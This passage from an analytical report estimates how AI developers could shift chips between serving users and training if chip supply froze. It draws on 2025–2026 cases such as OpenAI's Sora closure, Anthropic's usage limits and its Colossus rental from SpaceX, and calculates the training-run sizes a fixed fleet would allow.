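Anthropic has an unusually mixed fleet. Epoch AI thinks Amazon's Trainium2 chips plausibly made up over half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. The rest were Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, which need different software. About 700,000 of the Trainium2s, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, were on one campus in Indiana. That is about 40% of Anthropic's estimated total, and probably close to the most it could have put into one tightly linked run. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips, so it has less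 trouble with different makes of chip, but its chips are also spread over many sites.

Some of the chips that run a developer's models belong to another company, so the developer cannot move them to training. The clearest case is the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Since the two companies renegotiated their contract in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to those models, so it has little to offer Microsoft in exchange for giving up those sales.

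Anthropic has a stronger claim to the chips its cloud partners use to serve Claude, because it pays for them. Marketplace sales made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If they needed as much compute per dollar as other sales, these chips made up at most 13% of its compute in that period. But paying for the chips doesn't necessarily give Anthropic control of them, and a cloud company that handed them over for training would let down its own customers.

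### Lending chips overnight

Demand for serving varies over the day, so a developer with enough chips for the busiest hour has spare chips at other times. In one ByteDance cluster of about 4,000 serving chips, the share in use ranged from 42% before dawn to 95% in the evening. Meanwhile, training jobs on a separate cluster waited 51 minutes on average to start.

Li and colleagues designed Aryl, a scheduler that lends idle serving machines to training jobs. The software that manages serving determines how many servers it can spare and when they must be returned. Aryl lends whole servers, so training jobs never share a machine with user requests and slow them down. To return servers, Aryl first shrinks jobs that can run on fewer chips. If that doesn't free enough servers, it empties others, interrupting as few jobs as possible.

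They tested the design in a simulation based on 15 days of ByteDance's records, with 50,390 training jobs, 3,544 training chips and 4,160 serving chips.

| | No lending | Lending only | Lending and resizable jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait to start | 51 minutes | 37 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Average time from submission to completion | 4.6 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Chips in use across both clusters | 52% | 66% | 66% |

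*Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports almost the same gains for a later version of the scheduler. In a test on 64 real chips, Aryl cut the average wait by 28%. Each interruption took 63 seconds on average, including saving the job and loading it on another server. A frontier run would lose much more time, because the test used small jobs and excluded any that needed more than 16 chips.

ByteDance could lend only a modest amount of computing power. On average, 65% of the serving chips were in use, which left about 1,460 idle. Counting three T4s as one V100, the idle chips were worth about 490 training chips, or 14% of the training cluster. ByteDance could actually lend less than that, because the serving cluster has to keep some chips spare in case demand jumps.

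Other companies have similar spare capacity. Wu, Jiang and colleagues describe the same daily pattern at Tencent in *Resilience-Aware Elastic Scaling for Cloud-Native Online DL Training on Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*. *EasyScale* presents training software that keeps a model's accuracy the same when the number or type of chips changes. One company has deployed it in a serving cluster.

DeepSeek is an example of how much hardware a developer can free by training and serving on the same chips. It serves users on all the machines in the pool during the day and moves some of them to research and training at night. According to the account reproduced by Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average to serve users over 24 hours in late February 2025, each with eight H800s. The Chinese news site 智东西 (2025) reported a daily cost of $87,072, which equals the cost of the average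 number of servers at $2 per chip-hour.

The difference between the peak and the average is 51.25 servers, or 410 chips. DeepSeek could therefore have released about 18% of its peak serving capacity, averaged over the day. If it had released those chips only for eight hours each night, it would have had about 1,230 of them at a time. This estimate assumes that every server not serving users went to research.

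The freed chips could provide about 9,800 chip-hours a day. At that rate, they would take more than nine months to supply the chip-hours that V3 needed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 20,000 H800s and H100s, some of which its sister company High-Flyer used for trading. By that estimate, the freed chips were only about 2% of the total, partly because DeepSeek used only 2,224 chips to serve users even at the peak.

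Models that few people use leave their chips idle for longer. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to such models and counted a chip as free after 60 seconds without a request. By that measure, 48% of chip time was free. More than half of the free time fell in gaps of over an hour, but the median gap was 62 seconds. A chip had to return to serving users about 99 times a day. A developer would do better to skip the shortest gaps by lending a chip to training only after it has been idle for several minutes.

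Busy services also keep spare capacity for sudden demand. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) assumes that operators load serving chips to at most 80%, so 1,000 chips' worth of requests takes 1,250 chips. Another job could use that spare capacity only if it could stop within seconds.

These spare chips would be of little use to a tightly linked pre-training run, because the run would have to change size every morning and evening. But many small experiments can each run on a few servers. A developer could move those experiments to serving chips at night and let the main run use the training-cluster chips that had been reserved for them.

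### Training across distant sites

A developer that stopped serving customers could assign the freed chips to a training run permanently, but the chips would still be in the same locations. SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2025 that AI developers had many more chips than they used in any one run, because the chips were hard to bring together. The exception was xAI, which had all its chips in one place.

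One way around this is for the sites to exchange data less often. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a number of batches, called inner steps. The sites then combine the changes they made since the last exchange, and each continues from the combined model. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, works this way. It could run up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold.

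If V3 were trained across sites with 500 inner steps of 21 seconds each between exchanges, the sites would exchange data about every three hours. A link of about 4 billion bits a second could complete an exchange in that time, while exchanging data at every step would require 2 trillion bits a second. Developers can cut the traffic further by sending numbers with fewer bits, or by sending one part of the model while the chips continue training.

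The copies of the model at different sites diverge between exchanges, however, which lowers quality, and the effect grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Eight equal sites would therefore be equivalent to one site about five times as large as each. If the effect grows steadily with each doubling, two equal sites would be equivalent to one about 1.75 times as large, so a developer with a second site as large as its first would still be much better off using both.

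Nobody has shown that training over the internet works at frontier scale. The largest such pre-training runs that Epoch AI had found by December 2025 took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, at most roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total. One of them, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Its computers worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes, or about 16% of each cycle, exchanging data. The model was about as capable as a much smaller one trained with a similar amount of compute.

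The gap may have narrowed in 2026. At the end of 2025, a model with 72 billion parameters was training on Covenant AI's Templar network, which achieved about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A hundred days at that speed would give 8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 13 times as many as the largest earlier run used but only a sixtieth of the number used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI concluded that frontier-size training runs over the internet are probably feasible, but that the groups attempting them are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. These groups' runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would need five and a half years to catch up even if both trends continued. The difficulty of gathering chips matters little in a freeze, because a large developer already has them.

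A large company training across its own sites has better connections than volunteers do. *Decentralized Training Looms*, by Pluralis, which develops decentralized training, estimates that internet connections have between a hundredth and a thousandth of the bandwidth of connections inside a data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) therefore treats large companies training across their own sites separately from communities training over the internet. Microsoft and Google are building large data centres with dedicated connections between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an illustrative run that uses 10 gigawatts of power at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres.

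That analysis expects developers to build larger single sites before they try to make distant sites work together. They could not build larger sites in a freeze, so they would have a much stronger reason to try. The same methods can help with old hardware and failing chips, both of which would become more common as the frozen stock aged. Each site could also use a single type of chip, which would avoid some of the problems of mixing types.

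### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

Much of reinforcement learning looks like serving users, because the model generates the attempts, called rollouts, that it learns from. A program scores the rollouts for each task against each other, then the training chips adjust the model's parameters and send them to the chips that generate the next rollouts.

The chips that generate rollouts can work in small groups anywhere, because they only receive parameters and send back text. At 8 bits per parameter, a copy of a model the size of V3 takes about nine minutes to arrive over a link of 10 billion bits a second. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the chips keep working during the transfer with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind. A rollout of 30,000 tokens is about a hundred kilobytes of text.

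Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 showed that widely scattered hardware can contribute to one training run. More than 800 separate machines or groups of machines contributed rollouts, which are the model's attempts at problems, for a model with 32 billion parameters. The rollouts took four times as much compute as the training, partly because the project discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, since the model can't learn from them which attempts were better. Epoch AI calls it the largest decentralised run of its kind up to the end of 2025, though the model was far smaller than the leading ones.

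In a freeze, a developer could use this by moving work between sites. Suppose it has a training cluster of 100,000 chips running reinforcement learning, and rollouts take 80% of the compute, as they did for INTELLECT-2. Moving the rollouts to 80,000 serving chips of the same type elsewhere would free 80,000 chips in the cluster for pre-training. Users would lose as many chips as if the serving chips did the pre-training themselves, but the serving chips wouldn't have to join the tightly linked run.

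Rollouts take a lot of chip time for the arithmetic they involve, because the model generates them one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10%, and they don't explain the difference. A job that takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation would need about 28 million at 10% and 56 million at 5%. The chips with the highest memory bandwidth are the best for rollouts, and they also earn the most from serving agents.

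Chips that are free only at night can still do a great deal of this work. Each of DeepSeek's servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second. At that speed, the 51 servers it could release on average would generate about 66 billion tokens a day, enough for 2.2 million attempts of 30,000 tokens each. The real number would be lower, because that speed comes from serving conversations that averaged about 5,000 tokens, and longer attempts take more time per token.

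Rollouts are easy to interrupt. When users need a chip again, the developer loses only the unfinished rollouts, and it can save those if it has somewhere to store the cache. Interruptions lose more work when training agents, whose rollouts can last for hours. Sending an unreleased model to many sites also gives thieves more places to steal it from, and a developer might refuse for that reason alone.

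Moving rollouts to the chips that serve users solves only part of the problem, because a developer still has to pre-train the model first. But it could matter a great deal if reinforcement learning now takes about as much compute as pre-training, which Ord believed was true at xAI by late 2025. The same chips can also generate practice problems and other training data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists this among the jobs that don't need a quick response.

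### How soon each part could move

The times in this table are judgements based on the evidence above. No developer has published an account of moving a large serving fleet to a single training run.

| Time | Part of the serving fleet | Work it could take on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Chips that are idle at night or between requests | Rollouts, generated data, small experiments | DeepSeek does this for research; ByteDance's gains come mostly from simulation |
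| Days to weeks | Whole sites with a fast network between racks | Pre-training at that site | Judgement |
| Months | Distant sites, or chips that need new software or a better network | A share of one pre-training run | Small runs over the internet |
| Hardly at all | Chips that partners control, and weak or specialised chips | Little beyond what they do now | Contracts and chip designs |

The chips that could move within hours may be fewer than DeepSeek's figures suggest. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for serving and could free 18% of that half on average, it would gain about 160,000 for rollouts. But its users are probably spread over more time zones than DeepSeek's, so its demand likely falls less during quiet hours. Developers can also sell the spare capacity. DeepSeek has offered discounts at night, and a developer with a queue of batch jobs could fill the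 quiet hours without leaving any chips for research.

Switching a whole site from serving to training would take longer because the developer first has to send users elsewhere or turn them away. Changing the software is routine if the site has run training jobs before. The hard part would be finding a site that is large enough and has the right network, and developers that serve users from many small data centres might not have one.

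Joining distant sites would probably take months, since engineers would have to test the method on smaller models before committing most of the company's chips to one run. Moving the chips to one place would usually take months too. Cloud companies can install new racks within weeks at best, and only in buildings that already have enough power and cooling. Most developers would also need the owner's permission to move rented chips.

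Partner-run chips could still help training indirectly. A developer could ask its customers to buy the same model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, then train on the chips that had been serving them. This works only while the cloud companies have spare chips, which would happen less often as a freeze went on.

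## What firms did when chips ran short

In 2025 and 2026, demand for AI services repeatedly grew faster than developers could add hardware. For weeks or months, several developers had a nearly fixed number of chips, much as they would in a freeze, and had to choose between uses for them. No developer has described moving a large fleet of chips from serving users to a training run.

Supply responds slowly because data centres take a year or two to build, so developers must order them long before they need them. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the risk this creates. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion a year by late 2027. But Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough compute for that and revenue grew only fivefold a year, the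 company would go bankrupt. He chose to buy less and risk having too few chips. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was running at about $46 billion a year and Anthropic was short of chips.

### OpenAI's image surge

In March 2025, OpenAI released an image generator for its GPT-4o model. People used it to turn their photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, and at one point ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour. OpenAI did not have enough chips to meet the demand. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman announced temporary limits because "our GPUs are melting". OpenAI delayed the tool's release to free users and planned to allow them three images a day.

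Altman told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that OpenAI had borrowed computing capacity from its research division and slowed the release of new features (Okemwa, *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot of unnatural things"*). He said the company did not have hundreds of thousands of idle GPUs. He also warned of delays to future products, according to Techzine's *Why ChatGPT's popularity could crush OpenAI*.

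OpenAI moved chips from research to serving even while it was limiting its users. Altman did not say how many chips it moved, for how long, or whether they came from experiments or a final training run. Experiments seem more likely, because a developer can pause a few small jobs without stopping thousands of other chips.

Moving chips from research to serving is also easier than moving them from serving to training, because serving needs only small groups of chips. The episode therefore shows that research chips can help with a surge in demand, but it gives little evidence of how quickly serving chips could help with training.

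### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora, a video app it had launched in September 2025. The app generated short videos and showed them in a social feed. OpenAI also said it would shut down the service that let other companies' software use the Sora model. CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the frontier developers were short of processing power for both research and commercial work.

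OpenAI seems to have moved most of Sora's chips from serving one group of users to serving another. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that before announcing Sora's closure, OpenAI moved its computing resources to running a new model code-named Spud, which powers coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training a new model, so the closure may also have saved the chips that training would have used. The team stayed in research, working on simulations of the physical world for robotics.

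Estimates of how much Sora cost differ widely. "OpenAI Exits Video Generation" puts its losses at roughly $1 million a day. Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI spent $15 million a day making the videos. The lower figure is a loss after revenue, but revenue could explain the gap only if Sora earned about $14 million a day.

The higher figure, $15 million a day, is hard to believe as a lasting average. That would be about $5.5 billion a year, or more than 60% of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on serving all its users in 2025. Yet Sora's daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that. At $2 per chip-hour, $15 million a day would pay for about 310,000 chips, while $1 million a day would pay for about 21,000.

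If the true number of chips was closer to 21,000, closing Sora freed about 1% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, which would still have been a fifth to a half of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. A developer can gain a useful number of chips for a training run by closing a minor product, but it would have to close many such products to supply a much larger run.

OpenAI had other reasons besides the shortage to close Sora. The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora* reports that downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026. Film companies had complained about copyright, and OpenAI wanted to catch up with Anthropic in products for businesses. The closure ended a deal in which Disney was to invest $1 billion. OpenAI might well have kept allocating chips to a more popular or profitable video app.

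### Anthropic's limits at busy hours

Until May 2026, Anthropic lowered paying subscribers' usage limits at peak hours. These limits cap use of Claude Code, a coding agent included in its Pro and Max plans, in each five-hour period. On 6 May, Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction and doubled the five-hour limits, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). It also raised the limits for software that uses its Opus models directly. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the changes to new supplies of compute.

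Limiting use at peak hours is a fairly cheap way for Anthropic to free up chips. A programmer who waits until the evening can use chips that would otherwise be less heavily used, and Anthropic still collects the full subscription. Lowering the limit all day would save more computation, but much of it at times when chips were not scarce.

Usage limits reduce revenue later if subscribers leave. Ojha describes customers who reached their limits in 45 minutes. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that some users had been moving their work to Codex, OpenAI's competing coding product. Ojha also reports that Claude was available only about 99% of the time, which means about seven hours of downtime a month. The usual standard for internet services is 99.99%, or about four minutes of downtime a month.

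Raising prices would also have reduced demand. Ojha argues that developers avoided this because they were competing for new users, and instead rationed their services less visibly, through usage caps, slower answers and features reserved for certain customers. That makes sense if a developer expects to have enough chips to serve those users next year. In a long freeze, a developer would have much less reason to attract customers it could never serve, so prices would probably rise more.

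In the same half-year, Anthropic used most of its compute for research, training and internal work, leaving less for serving than customers wanted. The company does not disclose how it divides its compute, according to Tom's Hardware. It may have moved some chips from research to users during the worst shortages, but not enough to end them.

Some of that research later made serving cheaper. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Part of the cut came from lower prices and the rest from better efficiency, but Anthropic does not say how much came from each. If efficiency alone had cut the chip time per task by 20%, the same chips could have done 25% more tasks. A developer that had moved all its research chips to serving customers in the spring would have missed that gain in the autumn.

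### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Cloud companies must also decide how many chips to rent to customers, many of whom compete with them. Microsoft, for example, can rent a chip to a customer of its Azure cloud service, run its own AI products on it or use it for research. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and that Anthropic is struggling to get enough capacity from them.

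All three have nevertheless signed contracts with Anthropic, with minimum amounts of $110 billion for Amazon, $114.5 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. But Microsoft's contract starts only in November 2026, and much of the capacity the other two promised arrives later. Amazon's agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts, of which nearly 1 gigawatt was due by the end of 2026. Google and the chip designer Broadcom begin delivering another 5 gigawatts in 2027 under a separate agreement.

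These contracts are consistent with the reported reluctance, because a cloud company can promise Anthropic chips it hasn't installed yet without taking any from its own products. To provide more chips immediately, it may have to take them from its own products or from another customer. In a freeze, every new contract would present this difficulty.

### SpaceX rents its training cluster to a rival

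Some owners rented out existing chips. SpaceX's Colossus data centres were built up to develop Grok, a family of models that competes with Anthropic's Claude. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power, and Epoch AI estimates its computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic said the chips would directly improve its service for Pro and Max subscribers. Two weeks later, the companies expanded the deal to include part of Colossus 2, which had newer GB200 chips.

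SpaceX let another developer use its training cluster, Colossus 1, to serve users. The cluster made up about half of SpaceX's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

But SpaceX protected its most important training run. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), says Grok 5 was still training at Colossus 2. The prospectus also says SpaceX had enough capacity left for its own training and serving, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had said the company did not need all its chips. SpaceX therefore gave up other possible uses of Colossus 1, such as more experiments, a second large run or a bigger service for Grok users.

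SpaceX could hardly have earned as much from its own AI products as from Anthropic's rent. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, through May 2029, after a lower fee in May and June 2026. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX's whole AI division had revenue of $813 million in the third quarter of 2025. That rose to $7.6 billion a year later, and Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that most of the AI income came from renting out data centres to other developers.

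### The price of a rented chip

The contract also gives a rough price for computing power during a shortage. If Anthropic had rented only the 300,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, the price would have been

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) = $5.71 per H100-equivalent hour.

The true price was lower because the same payment also covered part of Colossus 2. The size of that part is uncertain, so the table shows how much the price depends on it.

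| H100-equivalents rented at Colossus 2 | Price per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $5.71 |
| 100,000 | $4.28 |
| 200,000 | $3.42 |
| 300,000 | $2.85 |
| 400,000 | $2.45 |

Denain and Wu used prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour for runs in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would bring that range to roughly $2 to $3.90. Ojha reports a faster rise for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 48% in about two months. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and asked customers to commit for several years.

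Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium for computing power. The price was ordinary if Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 was fairly large. It would have needed about 140,000 H100-equivalents there to bring the unit price down to $3.90, and about 360,000 to bring it down to $2.60.

Google's contract with SpaceX makes a premium more plausible. The agreed price of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs is about $11.50 per GPU-hour. If the GPUs are all GB200s, that is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, which is also above the usual range.

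Anthropic had good reasons to pay more than usual. It received the chips within weeks, and it could cancel on 90 days' notice instead of committing for five or ten years. It was also earning about $6.80 for each dollar it spent serving paying customers. At twice the normal rent, that would fall to about $3.40, still a good return. Subscribers on fixed fees would bring in less than the average, though, unless higher usage limits persuaded more people to subscribe or kept existing ones from leaving.

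The companies later enlarged the deal. According to its October filing, Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Payments would be about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the amount agreed in May, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expected to do in December 2026. At $2.60 to $5.71 an hour each, $3.1 billion a month would pay for 740,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1.2 million.

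The payments had already grown by the third quarter. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this nearly equals the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter. Neither company's filing connects the two figures, but the match supports Bloomberg's report.

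### Surges and lasting shortages

OpenAI took chips from research when demand jumped, while Anthropic left most of its compute in research during a shortage that lasted for months. The companies differ in many ways, but the length of the shortage probably matters too. Most experiments can wait a few weeks, but users who want an image will leave if the service stops working. If the shortage continues, waiting does more harm because it delays experiments that the developer needs for its next model.

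A freeze on chip supply would be more like Anthropic's shortage than OpenAI's surge in demand. Developers would know that no new chips were coming, and demand would probably outgrow their existing chips over many months. OpenAI's temporary use of research chips to serve users is therefore weak evidence that developers would keep diverting chips from training during a freeze.

None of these companies announced that it was cutting a service to make room for a larger training run, though they may have done so quietly to avoid upsetting customers. There is better evidence about which users lose service. OpenAI capped free images and closed an app that was losing money, and Anthropic limited subscribers at the hours when their use was most expensive. These choices fit the expectation that developers give up their least valuable requests first. But OpenAI also used research chips to make images,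 so developers may also protect services that attract new users.

SpaceX's decision suggests that a company with strong models but too few customers can earn more by renting its chips to a rival than by using them. In a freeze, rented chips might move between companies faster than chips move between serving and training within any one company, and a study of a single developer's fleet would miss this. The tenant could use the rented chips for either purpose. Anthropic said it would use Colossus 1 for subscribers, but that could also free some of its other chips for research.

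### What changes when no more chips are coming

All these companies expected to have more chips soon. Anthropic planned to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). A later amendment to its filing put its total commitments, including those for things other than compute, at about $895 billion. About $214 billion of that could still be cancelled or depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Even so, Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion under its commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, compared with compute spending of about $39 billion a year at its third-quarter pace.

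Expecting the shortage to be temporary made each sacrifice smaller. OpenAI could lend research chips to its image users because it expected to get them back. It could also reconsider closing Sora, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the company planned to bring the model back. Anthropic could ask subscribers to accept tighter limits for a few months. If developers expected such a shortage to last for years, they would have to choose permanently between uses for their chips, and customers would have more reason to look for other providers.

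SpaceX was also still expanding when it rented out Colossus 1. Its data-centre capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in September 2025 to 1.7 gigawatts a year later, so it could replace the chips it had given up. If its stock of chips had been fixed, it could not have replaced the half it rented out until the contract ended, and it would probably have asked for a higher price or refused.

Anthropic was also able to buy short-term capacity because suppliers were still adding chips. During a freeze, it could get more only by outbidding another user, and rents would rise if every developer tried this.

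In a freeze, the right to cancel the SpaceX contract could also favor SpaceX. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up this expensive capacity first, once its cheaper long-term chips arrive. A freeze would stop those chips from arriving, so Anthropic would want to keep the SpaceX capacity. SpaceX could use the clause to demand more rent or take the chips back for Grok, and Anthropic would have three months to decide which users or research projects to cut.

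## How large a training run a frozen stock would allow

Consider a developer with a million H100-equivalents, somewhat fewer than Anthropic probably had at the end of 2025. Its training run uses 16-bit arithmetic, at half the H100's 8-bit rating, reaches 40% utilisation and lasts 100 days. If every chip joins the run, its size is

1,000,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 2) × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

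That is almost seven times as large as Grok 4's run. It is an upper limit for a 100-day run, because the developer would have no chips left for anything else. The limit is proportional to the size of the fleet, and Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 would give 6.0 × 10²⁷ operations for OpenAI and 4.1 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic.

### Releasing chips in order of revenue lost

A developer that wanted to protect its income would first take chips for the training run from experiments, generating training data and serving its own staff, because these uses bring in no revenue. It would then take chips from free users, and finally from paying customers. The table divides the million-chip fleet in two ways, using Anthropic's spending split for the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's for 2025. It assumes that each use's share of chips equals its share of spending.

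| Chips in the run | Anthropic's split | OpenAI's split |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | 66% of fleet, 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 46% of fleet, 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| The same plus free users | 73%, 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 72%, 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| The same plus paying customers | 100%, 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 100%, 3.4 × 10²⁷ |

With either split, moving all the chips that serve paying customers to the training run would make it only about 1.4 times larger. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so this equals two to three months of growth. Moving a tenth of the fleet, which is more than a third of the chips that serve paying customers, would equal about one month of growth.

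Cutting off free users would enlarge the training run by about a tenth with Anthropic's split and by more than half with OpenAI's. OpenAI would also lose more, because many of its future subscribers start as free users.

Moving paying customers' chips to training would have enlarged a run more when Anthropic was smaller. Those customers used up to 44% of its compute in the first half of 2025, so adding their chips would have made a run up to 1.8 times as large, a gain equal to about four months of growth. Their share of compute may have risen again in the third quarter of 2026.

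### How this compares with an ordinary run

A developer would already be using some of its research chips for a final training run, so it would gain less than the whole 66%. OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final runs in 2024, out of a total compute bill that Epoch AI puts at $6.8 billion. That is about 7% of a year's compute. A run that used it all in 100 days would occupy a much larger share of the fleet while it lasted:

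7% × 365 ÷ 100 ≈ 26%.

The calculation assumes a single training run and a fleet of constant size. OpenAI's fleet grew quickly in 2024, so the 26% figure is only approximate for that year, but the assumption of a constant fleet suits a freeze well.

For the million-chip developer, an ordinary run would therefore use about 260,000 chips and perform about 8.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Adding all the other research chips would make the run 2.6 times larger, which equals about seven months of growth in training compute.

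The developer would take an extra 40% of its fleet away from other research for 100 days. Over a full year, that is only 11% of its compute, or about a sixth of its research compute.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimates so far assume good utilisation and chips that can all work together on a single run. If the developer keeps serving its paying customers and puts the other 73% of its chips into the run, it gets 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

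| Assumption | Range | Size of run | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of run | 60 to 330 days | 1.5 to 8.2 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 |
| Utilisation | 15% to 50% | 0.9 to 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.3 |
| Share of fleet that can join one run | 25% to 100% | 0.9 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 |
| Share of fleet kept for serving | 54% to none | 1.6 to 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit to 8-bit | 2.5 to 5.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 |

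Utilisation and the share of chips that can work together both affect the size of the training run more than the share used for serving does, even though the range for serving includes serving no users at all. A developer might therefore gain more from improving its networks and software than from cutting off customers.

Denain and Wu chose the low utilisation figure partly because the H800s in their study have slower memory and links than H100s. A fleet of H100s should achieve higher utilisation in pre-training, but reinforcement learning would lower the average. If half the chip time went to rollouts at 10% utilisation and half to pre-training at 40%, the average would be 25% and the run would shrink to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

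The low figure for chips that can work together comes from OpenAI's position in 2024. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, judged that OpenAI had one cluster of about 100,000 H100s and that its other chips, rented from at least three companies, were too scattered to allow a larger run. That cluster was about a quarter of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2024. An ordinary run would already fill it, so chips taken from experiments or customers elsewhere would add nothing to pre-training unless the developer could train across distant sites.

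Other developers may have much larger sites. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. On the assumptions used here, that site alone could perform 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nearly five times as many as Grok 4's training run used.

Errors in these assumptions multiply. If only a quarter of a fleet of a million H100-equivalents could join the run, and the run reached 15% utilisation, it would perform 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, fewer than Grok 4 needed. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would recover part of the loss. The table doubles the operations for 8-bit arithmetic based on the H100's rated speeds, but Denain and Wu count an H800 as only about 1.5 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit.

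### A longer run

The length of a training run has the largest effect on its size, and a freeze would give developers a reason to choose longer runs. Epoch AI has estimated the longest sensible training run from trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets. A developer that waits before starting can use better chips and methods, but it has less time left before its release date.

A simplified version of this reasoning fits in one formula. Suppose chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year, and the developer can't change either once the run has started. If it starts at time *s* and must finish at time *T*, the value of the run is proportional to

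*g*^*s* × (*T* − *s*).

If a training run must end by a given date and uses only the chips and methods available when it starts, its effective compute is highest when it lasts 1/ln *g* years, where *g* is the factor by which the developer's effective compute grows each year. If the developer's fleet quadruples every year and its methods become three times as efficient, *g* is 12 and the best length is about five months. In a freeze only the methods improve, so *g* falls to 3 and the best length rises to about eleven months.

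An eleven-month run on 22% of the fleet would use as much compute as a 100-day run on 73% of it. The developer could then keep serving all its customers and continue most of its experiments, but it would wait almost eight months longer for the model. That delay is easier to accept if competitors face the same freeze.

The result depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If they improved sixtyfold a year, as MIRI's estimate for recent progress suggests, the best run length in a freeze would be only about three months, because a longer run would finish with badly outdated methods. The formula also leaves out the income a model could earn by being finished sooner, which favours shorter runs.

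### What stopping experiments would cost

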